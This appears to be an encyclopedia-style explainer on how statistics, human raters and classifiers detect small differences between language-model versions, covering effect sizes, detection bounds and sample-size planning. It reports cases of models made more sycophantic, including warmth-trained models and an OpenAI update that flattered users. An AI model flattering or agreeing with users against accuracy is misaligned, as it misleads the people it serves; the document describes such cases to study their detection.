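# Detecting small differences between AI outputs: what human raters and automated classifiers can and cannot tell apart

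## What it means for a difference between model outputs to be detectable

A difference between a language model's outputs under two conditions is detectable when some procedure, such as a panel of readers or a computer program, can use the outputs to tell the conditions apart better than guessing would. The conditions might be an older and a newer version of the model, two different settings, or two groups of users, and the outputs may differ in tone, length, accuracy or choice of words. Developers need to detect such differences whenever they replace one version of a model with another, and users need to when they suspect that a service has become worse. The methods for doing so come largely from statistics and the psychology of perception.

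Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, created two such conditions on purpose. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone, told it to keep the content the same, and trained five language models further on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates averaged 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals' on the same questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm and original versions scored about the same on two standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that one small model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

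A reader could tell little from a single answer in this experiment about whether the original or the warm version of a model wrote it. The original models already erred on 4 to 35 percent of the questions, depending on the task, so either version could have given a right or a wrong answer. Across all 439,792 scored answers, however, the warm versions' error rate is higher by far more than chance would produce.

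### Three questions

The experiment raises three separate questions. Do the two versions differ at all across everything they might write? Can a detector tell from one answer which version wrote it? Given many answers from each version, can a detector tell that the two sets differ?

Two versions of a model differ systematically if their output distributions differ. A distribution is the full range of outputs that a model could give, together with the probability of each. Whether the distributions differ does not depend on whether anyone looks for a difference, but it does depend on the prompts. When Ibrahim and colleagues added expressions of sadness to the questions, the gap in errors between warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. When they added expressions of admiration or deference towards the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. A claim that two versions differ, or that they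 do not, therefore applies to a particular range of uses.

The other two questions concern detectability, which depends on the detector and on how much data it has. If the two distributions are identical, no detector can beat guessing except by luck, however many outputs it receives. If they differ slightly, the best possible detector will do slightly better than guessing on a single output (the next section covers how much better), and that small advantage adds up over many outputs. It is therefore common for a large sample to reveal a difference clearly even though nobody can reliably tell which distribution a single text came from. *Human or Machine?* (Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi, 2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of game-theory problems written by professors and by GPT-5. Evaluators averaged 50.9 percent correct, but their pooled judgements showed that the two kinds of problem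 differed. That study compared people's writing with a model's, but the same pattern can arise between two conditions of one model.

### Why one pair of outputs settles so little

People often compare two versions of a model by giving each the same prompt and reading the two answers side by side. This is difficult because even the same model, given the same prompt twice, will usually write two different texts. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains for the company's Claude models. The model repeats this for every word, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer.

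Two answers can be expected to differ even if the conditions that produced them are identical. Matching answers don't prove that the conditions are the same, either, because two different conditions may give the same answer to an easy question but not to a harder one, or agree on one draw and disagree on the next.

The tester can control some of this randomness through a setting called temperature, which governs how freely the model departs from its most probable words. Ibrahim and colleagues set it to 0.8 for their open-ended questions, which leaves plenty of variation. At a temperature of zero, the model should always take the most probable word, so a pair of answers is more informative, but only about the one prompt tested.

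The exception is an output that one condition almost never produces. In August 2025, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. One such answer is strong evidence of a fault. Most answers from the faulty servers may have looked normal, though, so a normal answer is only weak evidence that the server is working properly.

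### "Nobody could tell" and "there is no difference"

If two conditions produce the same distribution of outputs, nobody can reliably tell them apart. But when nobody could tell them apart, the distributions may still differ, because that result applies only to the people or tests used and the amount of data they had. Developers have several times learnt this from their own products.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's messages.) The line limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had shown no loss of quality. After users complained about the tool, the company ran a broader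 set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. If the drop was real, the earlier tests had failed to detect it. The post gives no margin of error, and one bad score among several evaluations can occur by chance, though the drop appeared in both of the models named.

The faults of 2025 are a firmer example because engineers eventually found their causes in the system itself and did not have to infer them from the outputs. From 5 August that year, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained, but the company at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often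 recovers from isolated mistakes.

Detection methods can also give conflicting results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before release, the company's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions. Some expert testers, however, had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. None of its routine pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured, among other things, whether users liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect sycophancy, and more data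 of the same kind might only have confirmed that users liked the new version.

### Describing the size of a difference

An analyst comparing two sets of texts usually turns each text into a number, such as a warmth score, a word count, or a 1 for a wrong answer and a 0 for a right one. Each set then has a distribution of scores, and a difference between the two averages is called a mean shift.

A mean shift is hard to interpret until one knows how much the scores vary anyway. In the warmth experiment the original models wrote 877 characters per answer on average and the warm models 734, a gap of 143. If nearly all answers under each condition were within a few characters of their average, one look at the length would identify the version. If answers ranged from one line to several pages, the gap would be lost in the variation. The usual measure of such variation is the standard deviation,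 which is roughly the typical distance of a score from its average. Dividing the gap by it gives the standardised mean difference:

d = (average under one condition − average under the other) ÷ standard deviation within a condition

If the standard deviation were 143 characters, an invented figure, d would be 1; if it were 715, d would be 0.2. The measure is often called Cohen's d, after the American psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen, who offered 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large differences. These marks are conventions, and a d of 0.2 in the rate of dangerous medical advice could matter a great deal.

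The size of a difference can also be described by overlap. If the two distributions of scores are drawn as curves, each enclosing an area of 1, their overlap is the area that lies under both curves. One minus that area is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when no output could come from both conditions. The definition also works for whole texts, although the distribution over every text a model might write can't be drawn in practice.

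The two measures can give different results because the standardised mean difference, d, captures only a change in the average of one chosen score. If a new version writes some answers much longer than before and others much shorter, so that the average length stays the same, d for length is zero even though the distributions differ. Similarly, a fault that spoils one answer in a hundred will barely change an average.

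### Describing the performance of a detector

The usual terms for how well a detector works come from signal detection theory, which psychologists such as John Swets adapted from electronics to the study of perception. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), for example, ten people listened to speech clips and judged whether the speaker sounded frustrated or neutral. They called 55.8 percent of the frustrated clips frustrated, which is their true positive rate, or hit rate. They also called 25.2 percent of the neutral clips frustrated, which is their false positive rate, or false-alarm rate. The same terms apply to written answers, although these percentages do not carry over because the clips are not model text.

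Neither rate means much alone, because a listener who always answers "frustrated" has a perfect true positive rate even if they can't tell the clips apart. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart, from the threshold at which a person is willing to say "frustrated". These listeners leaned towards "neutral". Their sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), was 0.81. Like d, d′ is measured in standard deviations, but it describes the distance between the two kinds of clip as the listener perceives them, whereas d describes a score measured in the material. On the study's scale, which was fixed in advance, the frustration counted as "perceptible but subtle".

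Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so the analyst must choose a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random output from one condition than to a random output from the other. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

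All of these measures concern single outputs. A test that compares two sets of outputs has its own error rates. It usually starts from the assumption that the two distributions are the same, and reports a difference only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. The analyst chooses the significance level, commonly 5 percent, which is the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. Power is the probability that the test finds a difference of a stated size when it exists. Analysts often aim for 80 percent, which still means missing one such difference in five. Power increases with the size of the difference and the number of outputs, and decreases with a stricter significance level.

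The significance level is different from the false positive rate for single outputs. Listeners who misjudge a quarter of the neutral clips can still contribute to a test that raises a false alarm only one time in twenty, because the test accounts for their usual errors. With hundreds of thousands of answers, a statistically significant difference can be too small for any user to care about, so a report of significance also needs an estimate of the difference's size.

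### The kinds of detector

Human raters are the natural choice for finding out what users will notice. They can respond to qualities that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In the voice experiment, individual listeners judged between 54 and 69 of 100 clips correctly, while the majority vote of all ten was correct on 71. The language models that the researchers tested on the same clips got 48 to 50 right, no better than chance, so they could not detect the frustration that people could hear.

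A trained classifier learns from outputs labeled by condition which features separate them, then sorts outputs it has not seen. It may rely on a feature that the analyst isn't interested in. The warm models wrote shorter answers, so a classifier could tell their answers from the original models' by length alone. Length could also have affected Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis of errors, but the gap in accuracy fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points when they controlled for it.

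A language-model judge is a language model prompted to rate, compare or classify outputs in place of a person. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to mark answers right or wrong, and compared its decisions with human annotations on 470 outputs. They measured warmth with a fixed formula that uses GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate whether a text is more probable after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". They also checked the formula's results against human ratings.

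Distribution tests compare two sets of outputs as wholes. They may count how often each word occurs, or measure whether texts from the same condition resemble one another more than they resemble texts from the other condition. These tests can detect a slight change in word frequencies that no reader would notice, and they don't need to identify which set any single output came from.

Finally, some tests need a secret key. A provider can use a key to influence the random draws by which its model picks words, leaving a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text. Someone with the key can work out which words the key favoured at each point and count how many of them appear. To someone without it, the same words can look like ordinary random choices.

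## Working out how much a single output can reveal

The overlap between two conditions' outputs limits how often even the best detector can tell which condition produced a single output. This limit is easiest to calculate when the detector has only one score for each output, such as its warmth or length.

### Two bell curves a small distance apart

Suppose the scores under each condition follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation. In units of that standard deviation, condition A averages 0 and condition B averages d.

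A detector receives one score and must decide whether the output came from condition A or B. If outputs come equally often from each, it does best by choosing the condition whose curve is higher at that score. The curves cross at d/2, halfway between the averages, so the detector should answer A below that point and B above it.

For an output from A, this rule gives the right answer whenever the score falls below d/2. Statisticians write the probability of that as Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution lying less than x standard deviations above its average. The same holds for B by symmetry, so

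best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

To find the AUC, draw one output at random from each condition and subtract A's score from B's. The result also follows a normal distribution. Its average is d, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent scores (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The chance that B's output has the higher score is therefore

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

To the right of the crossing point, the overlap is the upper tail of A's curve, with area Φ(−d/2), and to the left it is the matching tail of B's curve. Together they give

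overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

| d | Overlap | Best accuracy on one output | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.0% | 52.0% | 0.528 |
| 0.2 | 92.0% | 54.0% | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 59.9% | 0.638 |
| 0.8 | 68.9% | 65.5% | 0.714 |

At a d of 0.2, which Cohen called small, the best possible detector judging a single output is right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Even at 0.8, which he called large, it is wrong about a third of the time. The AUC is higher than the accuracy because it describes an easier task, in which the detector receives one output from each condition and must say which is which. At a d of 0.2, the best possible accuracy on that task is 55.6 percent.

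When d is 0.2, even an extreme output is weak evidence of which condition produced it. An output that scores two standard deviations above the crossing point is only 1.49 times as probable under B as under A. If the two conditions were equally likely beforehand, this score raises the probability of B from 50 to 60 percent.

These figures apply only to a detector that uses the score alone. Two versions of a model could differ in length by a d of 0.2 and still be easy to tell apart if one always ended with a question and the other never did. The figures also depend on the shape of the curves, and the curve for answer length often has a long right tail.

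### A ceiling for any two distributions

The total variation distance, or TV, gives a ceiling that doesn't depend on bell curves or on any particular score. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives it by imagining a detector that knows exactly how probable every possible text is under each condition. The detector picks the condition that makes the text more probable, so it errs only when the text came from the other one. With equal numbers from each condition, each possible text adds half the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. Added up over all texts, this comes to half the overlap. Since the overlap is 1 − TV,

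best accuracy = 1 − (1 − TV)/2 = (1 + TV)/2

Suppose that two versions of a model differ only in how they begin their answers. Version A opens 50 percent of them with "Sure", 30 percent with "Certainly" and 20 percent with something else. For version B the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The overlap is 40 + 30 + 20, or 90 percent, so TV is 0.1. The best detector answers A when it sees "Sure", B when it sees something else, and guesses on "Certainly". It is right 55 percent of the time. Schnell writes about telling human writing from AI writing, but the derivation does not depend on that, so the formula also applies to two conditions of one model.

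Turning a text into a score can reduce the separation between the conditions but can't increase it, so a detector's accuracy puts a minimum on TV. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that TV must be at least twice the accuracy minus 1. For example, a detector with a true accuracy of 60 percent shows that TV is at least 0.2. A detector with 50 percent accuracy doesn't show that TV is small, because another detector might be more accurate.

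The formula assumes equal numbers of outputs from each condition. If one answer in a hundred comes from a faulty server, a detector that labels every answer "normal" is right 99 percent of the time but never detects a fault. Most of a more sensitive detector's flags can still be wrong. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 student essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly will flag 95 of the AI essays and 495 of the human ones, so only 16 percent of its flags are right. If half the essays were AI-written, 95 percent of its flags would be right. The same arithmetic applies to answers from a faulty server.

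TV also depends on the prompts. Schnell contrasts a detector that has only a finished essay with an examiner who can choose questions that a human and a machine would answer differently. Like the examiner, someone comparing two versions of a model can usually choose prompts that widen the gap, as expressions of sadness did in the warmth experiment, but a user who has only saved answers can't. Choosing each prompt based on the earlier answers can't lower the ceiling on accuracy, since the tester could always use a fixed list instead.

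### The debate about detecting AI text

Much of the work applying these bounds to language models comes from a debate over whether anyone can reliably tell AI text from human text. An early paper, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020), showed that the better a model predicts real text, the harder its output is to distinguish from real text. The best-known exchange took place in 2023.

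Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector's AUC can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

In the proof, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging the lower of these two limits over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.68, and an AUC above 0.9 requires a TV of more than about 0.55. TV must be even larger when few false accusations are acceptable. For example, a detector that catches 90 percent of AI texts while flagging only 1 percent of human ones needs a TV of at least 0.89.

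Sadasivan and colleagues then argued that detection would become harder as models learnt to imitate people more closely. Their evidence was limited, because nobody can calculate TV directly for real texts of any substantial length. They measured it exactly on artificial sequences three symbols long. For GPT-2, a model from 2019, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. In both cases larger models came closer to the text they were imitating.

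The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies to two conditions of one model. The forecast doesn't apply to this case, because a new version of a model isn't trained to imitate the old one, and its developer may well want it to write differently.

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound holds for a single text, but that a detector often has more than one. For instance, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. If n texts all come from the same source, the relevant TV is the distance between the distributions of whole sets of n texts. This distance approaches 1 as n grows, unless the distributions of single texts are identical. They estimated that detection takes on the order of 1/TV² texts, where TV is the distance for a single text. That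 is about 100 texts for a TV of 0.1 and 10,000 for a TV of 0.01, multiplied by a factor that depends on the desired AUC.

Averaging the scores of n independent outputs leaves the gap between the conditions unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so d grows by a factor of √n. At a d of 0.2, a detector that receives 100 outputs, all from one condition, has an effective d of 2. If the scores follow bell curves, it can identify the condition correctly 84 percent of the time. Outputs that depend on one another, such as successive sentences on one topic, each add less information, so more are needed, according to Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for that case.

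They also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia passages, comparing human text with text from GPT-2 and other models. Giving a simple word-based classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 73 to 97 percent. If the classifier's scores for human and AI text followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUC to only about 81 percent, so how the researchers built the training pairs may have contributed to the larger gain.

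Their theoretical claim that the best possible detector attains the AUC bound for any pair of distributions is also too strong. For two bell curves with a d of 0.2, TV is 0.08 and the bound is 0.577, but the best AUC is 0.556. The best detector reaches the limit on accuracy, (1 + TV)/2, which concerns a single threshold. The AUC covers all thresholds, and for most pairs of distributions even the best detector doesn't reach the limit at every one.

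The two results are compatible, as Schnell also concludes. Sadasivan and colleagues described what a given amount of evidence can reveal, and Chakraborty and colleagues described how that changes with more evidence. Which result matters depends on the use. A teacher with one essay can't collect 100 independent samples from the same source, but a developer comparing two versions can generate thousands of outputs and knows that each batch comes from a single version. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply therefore fits this case better than plagiarism detection.

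Later work has mostly refined one side or the other. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) repeats the pessimistic forecast that detection will be possible only until models approximate human writing closely enough. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the many-sample argument to machine text that is partly human-like. If half of the passages contain no signal, its guarantee requires four times as much text. This result applies directly to a new model version that changes only some parts of its answers.

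Garland objects that both sides in 2023 assumed a single, known distribution of human writing, whereas a university has many students who write differently and whom the assessor may not know. Suppose 10 percent of them write so much like an AI that TV is only 0.05. Any detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 7.5 percent of honest students' essays on average. Garland uses these figures only as an illustration. A developer who can sample both versions on the same prompts largely avoids this problem. A user who suspects a service has changed but kept no earlier answers doesn't know the old distribution, and so is closer to the assessor's position.

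### How small shifts combine

A detector can add up small differences across the features of a single output, much as it can across outputs. Suppose that 25 features, such as sentence length, warmth and the number of hedging words, vary independently and each shift by a d of 0.1 between the conditions. The average total of the 25 standardized scores then shifts by 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. The total has a standard deviation of √25 = 5, so the combined d is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5.

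A reader who uses only one feature can be right at most 52 percent of the time, while a detector that uses all 25 can reach 60 percent. More generally, if the features are independent, the square of the combined d is the sum of the squares of the features' separate d values.

Real features are usually correlated. Longer answers tend to contain more hedging words, for example, simply because they contain more words. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give the general formula for normal distributions, which takes every correlation into account. For two features with shifts d₁ and d₂ and correlation r within each condition, it reduces to

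combined d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

When correlated features shift in the same direction, they partly repeat the same information. If every pair of the 25 features above had a correlation of 0.2, the combined d would fall from 0.5 to 0.21, and the best possible accuracy would fall from 60 to 54 percent. Adding more features of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the combined d only to 0.22.

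Correlation can also make a difference easier to detect. Suppose that length and the number of hedging words have a correlation of 0.8, and that a new version writes slightly shorter answers with slightly more hedging, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations. Neither change is noticeable alone, but the combination is unusual because shorter answers normally contain less hedging. The combined d is 0.32, compared with 0.14 if the two features were independent, and a detector that considers both can be right 56 percent of the time.

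These ceilings apply to a detector that already knows how much weight to give each feature. A detector that has to learn the weights from examples will do worse, and Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for how much worse when the number of features is large and the correlations are known. With 25 features, a combined d of 0.5 and 100 training outputs from each condition, the expected accuracy is about 56 percent instead of 60. With 1,000 training outputs from each condition, it is 59 percent. Adding 975 features that don't differ between the conditions lowers this to 53 percent, because the detector picks up chance patterns in the useless features.

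### A small shift in every output or a large one in a few

In the cases so far, every output shifts a little, but a new version might leave 99 percent of its answers unchanged and make the other 1 percent much worse. If the bad answers score two standard deviations lower on some measure of quality, the average moves by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 standard deviations. To detect a shift of that size with 80 percent power, a comparison of averages needs about 39,000 outputs per condition (the next section explains the calculation).

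Counting the outputs that score more than 2.5 standard deviations below the normal average works better, because ordinary outputs rarely score that low. About 0.6 percent of outputs fall below that threshold without the fault and 0.9 percent with it. Detecting this difference takes about 13,000 outputs per condition.

The task is much easier if the bad outputs have a mark that never otherwise occurs. Thai characters in an answer to an English prompt, as in the Claude fault of 2025, are close to such a mark. If 1 percent of the faulty version's outputs are marked, the probability that a sample of 300 contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A tester who examines 300 outputs therefore has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one marked output.

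A single output reveals almost nothing in this case either. If the two versions are otherwise identical, TV is 0.01 and the best possible accuracy is 50.5 percent. A uniform shift with a d of 0.025 has the same TV and the same best possible accuracy, yet a tester comparing averages would need about 25,000 outputs per condition to detect it. Although TV determines how much one output can reveal, the number of outputs a tester needs depends on more than TV.

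Another measure, the squared Hellinger distance, better indicates how many outputs are needed to tell two conditions apart. To calculate it, one takes the square root of each text's probability under each condition, squares the difference between the two roots, and sums the results over all texts. The square roots give extra weight to texts that are rare under one condition and practically impossible under the other. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) describes the standard result that the number of samples needed to tell two known distributions apart is 1 divided by this distance, up to a constant factor.

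*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) puts the squared Hellinger distance between TV² and 2 × TV. The number of outputs needed can therefore range from the order of 1/TV to the order of 1/TV². The unique mark is near the low end of that range and the uniform shift is near the high end, so Chakraborty and colleagues' figure of 1/TV² is the worst case.

The advantage of a mark depends on the tester knowing in advance what to look for and how often it appears in normal outputs. If the mark also occurs in one normal answer in a thousand, there is a 26 percent chance that 300 answers from a normal version will contain it at least once. A tester who reads 300 answers looking for anything strange will almost certainly find something, whichever version wrote them.

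## Deciding how many outputs and judgements to collect

A tester comparing two averages can work out in advance how many outputs the comparison needs. The number depends mainly on the size of the difference, so the tester must first decide on the smallest difference worth finding, such as the smallest that would matter to users or stop a release.

### Comparing two averages

Suppose the tester scores n outputs from each condition. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, the gap between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), which statisticians call its standard error. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, reports one at the 5 percent level when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal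 to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n per condition ≈ 15.7/d²

| d | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of outputs needed. Raising the power from 80 to 90 percent increases that number by only about a third, because the constant rises from 15.7 to 21.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the same reasoning gives

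n per condition ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Anthropic's broader evaluations of Claude Code, for example, eventually showed a drop of 3 percent. If the success rate fell from 80 to 77 percent (invented figures), a test with separate tasks for each condition would need about 2,940 tasks per condition to detect it.

A tester whose sample size is fixed can rearrange the first formula to find the minimum detectable effect, d = 3.96/√n. This is 0.40 with 100 outputs per condition and 0.125 with 1,000.

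A test can still detect a smaller difference by luck, but the result will overstate its size. With 100 outputs per condition and a true d of 0.2, the power is 29 percent. The observed d must reach 0.28 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true difference by more than a third.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a barely significant difference between two open models. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 percentage points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. One standard significance test found the gap significant, but a more exact version did not. Detecting a gap of that size with 80 percent power would take about twice as many questions. The same is true of any result that only just reaches significance, because 1.96² is about half of 2.80².

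Detecting a d of 0.2 takes more outputs here than in the earlier pooling example, where a batch of 100 raised accuracy from 54 to 84 percent. This is partly because both distributions were already known in that example, and the detector only had to decide which one the batch came from. A tester comparing two conditions usually has to estimate both averages. If a developer has a very large archive of the old version's answers to the same kinds of prompts, one average is practically known, and the developer needs only about 196 outputs from the new version instead of 392.

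Pooling also requires that the outputs share a condition. During the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 fault, 16 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If the fault shifted some score by a d of 0.2 on those requests, the average over all requests in that hour would have shifted by only 0.032. Detecting that shift would take about 15,300 outputs per condition, but far fewer would be needed if we knew which server produced each answer.

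### Counting preferences

Many evaluations show people two answers and ask which is better. The relevant measure is then the preference margin δ, which is 0.06 if 56 percent of judgements favour one condition. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 90 percent power:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

A 56 percent win rate therefore needs 731 judgements. With 80 percent power the constant is 1.96 and the number falls to 545.

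Lee counts only judgements that favour one side, and ties are common when two models are close. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. At that rate, a tester would need about 930 judgements to get 731 usable ones.

Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 usable votes each and found that six had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes 506 votes to detect. Across all 34 pairs, the median was 0.321, which takes only 26. These are mostly comparisons between different models, however, and two successive versions of one model may well be closer.

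Lee also reports small margins for 41 percent of the model pairs on a site for comparing code. That figure is less reliable because it includes pairs with as few as 10 votes. A win rate based on 10 votes has a standard error of about 16 points, so many of those margins could be far from their true values.

Pilot studies have the same problem. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 judgements first and putting the observed margin into the formula. In the worked example, 56 percent of 50 pilot judgements favour one model, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 42 to 70 percent for the win rate. Detecting a true rate of 70 percent would take only 66 judgements, but detecting one of 51 percent would take 26,300. A pilot of this size can show that a difference is large, but it can't reliably distinguish a margin of 0.06 from one of 0.01. It is safer to plan around the smallest margin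 that matters.

Lee proves that concentrating judgements on the most revealing prompts does not substantially help when all types of prompt are about equally informative. In that case, dividing the judgements among types in proportion to their frequency works about as well as any other scheme. Lee also tried a two-stage scheme that collects some judgements on every type and the rest on the types with the largest observed margins. On replayed Arena votes, this scheme brought no gain on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated prompts, it raised the average power across 15 model pairs from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, which is still far too low.

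The proof concerns how to divide judgements among given types of prompt, so it doesn't rule out choosing different prompts, such as the emotional ones that widened the gap in the warmth experiment. Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. For model pairs in both datasets, win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than in the Arena, but the median margin was also slightly smaller (0.285 compared with 0.321). A difference found on prompts chosen to reveal it may also be much smaller in ordinary use.

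### From a difference in scores to a preference

If raters always choose the output with the higher true quality, the share of judgements favouring the better condition equals the AUC, so d determines the preference margin δ. At a d of 0.2, the AUC is 55.6 percent, so δ is 0.056 and the test needs about 830 judgements for 90 percent power.

With 80 percent power, the test needs about 620 pairs. Comparing exact quality scores would need only 392 outputs per condition. Preferences take more data because they show which output was better but not by how much. For small differences, a test based on perfect preferences needs about 57 percent more pairs than one based on exact scores.

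People may find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. If their scores are noisy enough, preferences can be the better choice even though they record less information. A pilot can measure which method is more efficient for a particular task.

### Noise in the ratings

Real raters overlook things, interpret the scale differently and change their minds. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between outputs, with the rest coming from the raters. Noise that is the same under both conditions leaves the gap between the averages unchanged but makes the scores more spread out, so

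observed d = true d × √reliability

With a true d of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, the observed d is 0.126, and the tester needs 15.7 ÷ (0.2² × 0.4), or about 981 outputs per condition, instead of 392. Preference tests also need more data. If each rater's impression of each output has a reliability of 0.4, the better condition is preferred in only 53.6 percent of comparisons, and the number of judgements needed for 90 percent power rises from 830 to about 2,070.

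Averaging several people's ratings of each output removes part of the noise. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × reliability]

where "reliability" on the right is that of a single rating. Three ratings raise it from 0.4 to 0.67. The table shows the effect on the sample for a true d of 0.2 and 80 percent power.

| Ratings per output | Outputs per condition | Ratings per condition |
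|---|---|---|
| 1 | 981 | 981 |
| 2 | 687 | 1,374 |
| 3 | 589 | 1,766 |
| 5 | 510 | 2,551 |
| 10 | 451 | 4,513 |

For each condition, collecting three ratings per output instead of one reduces the number of outputs needed by 392 but requires 785 more ratings. Rating a new output improves the estimate more than rating an old one again, because it averages out both the rater's error and the variation between outputs. Even with perfectly reliable ratings, the tester would need 392 outputs per condition.

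Outputs from a language model usually cost far less than human ratings, so the best use of a rating budget is normally to rate as many outputs as possible once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated evaluations and found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice.

A tester who never collects a second rating can't estimate how reliable the ratings are, though. Having two people rate a sample of perhaps 100 outputs gives a rough estimate without doubling the budget.

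### When to collect more ratings of each output

Extra ratings make sense when outputs are scarce or expensive. An output might be the result of a programming task that takes hours to run, or there may be only 200 saved answers from a version that the provider has withdrawn. If both can be bought, the most economical number of ratings per output is

√[(cost of an output ÷ cost of a rating) × (1 − reliability) ÷ reliability]

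At a reliability of 0.4, three ratings per output are best if an output costs six times as much as a rating. If the two cost the same, the formula gives 1.2, so one rating per output is enough.

Several studies nevertheless recommend far more ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than fewer within a fixed budget. They fitted simulations to human ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then compared a model that matched the human ratings with a slightly distorted one. Their main measure was the absolute difference between a model's average response to an item and the average human rating of that item, averaged over all items.

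This measure uses absolute distances, so a rating that is too high on one item cannot cancel one that is too low on another, as it can in an ordinary average. Noisy ratings therefore make both models look inaccurate and hide a small additional error in one of them. Collecting more ratings per item reduces that noise before the calculation takes the absolute value. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

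More ratings per answer are also necessary when the aim is to measure disagreement among raters. A new version might write answers that some people like much more and others much less, leaving the average rating unchanged. One rating per answer can't distinguish disagreement about an answer from differences between answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology that reached the same conclusion. Comparisons based on majority votes did best with many items and few raters, while capturing the full range of opinions generally took more than ten raters per item.

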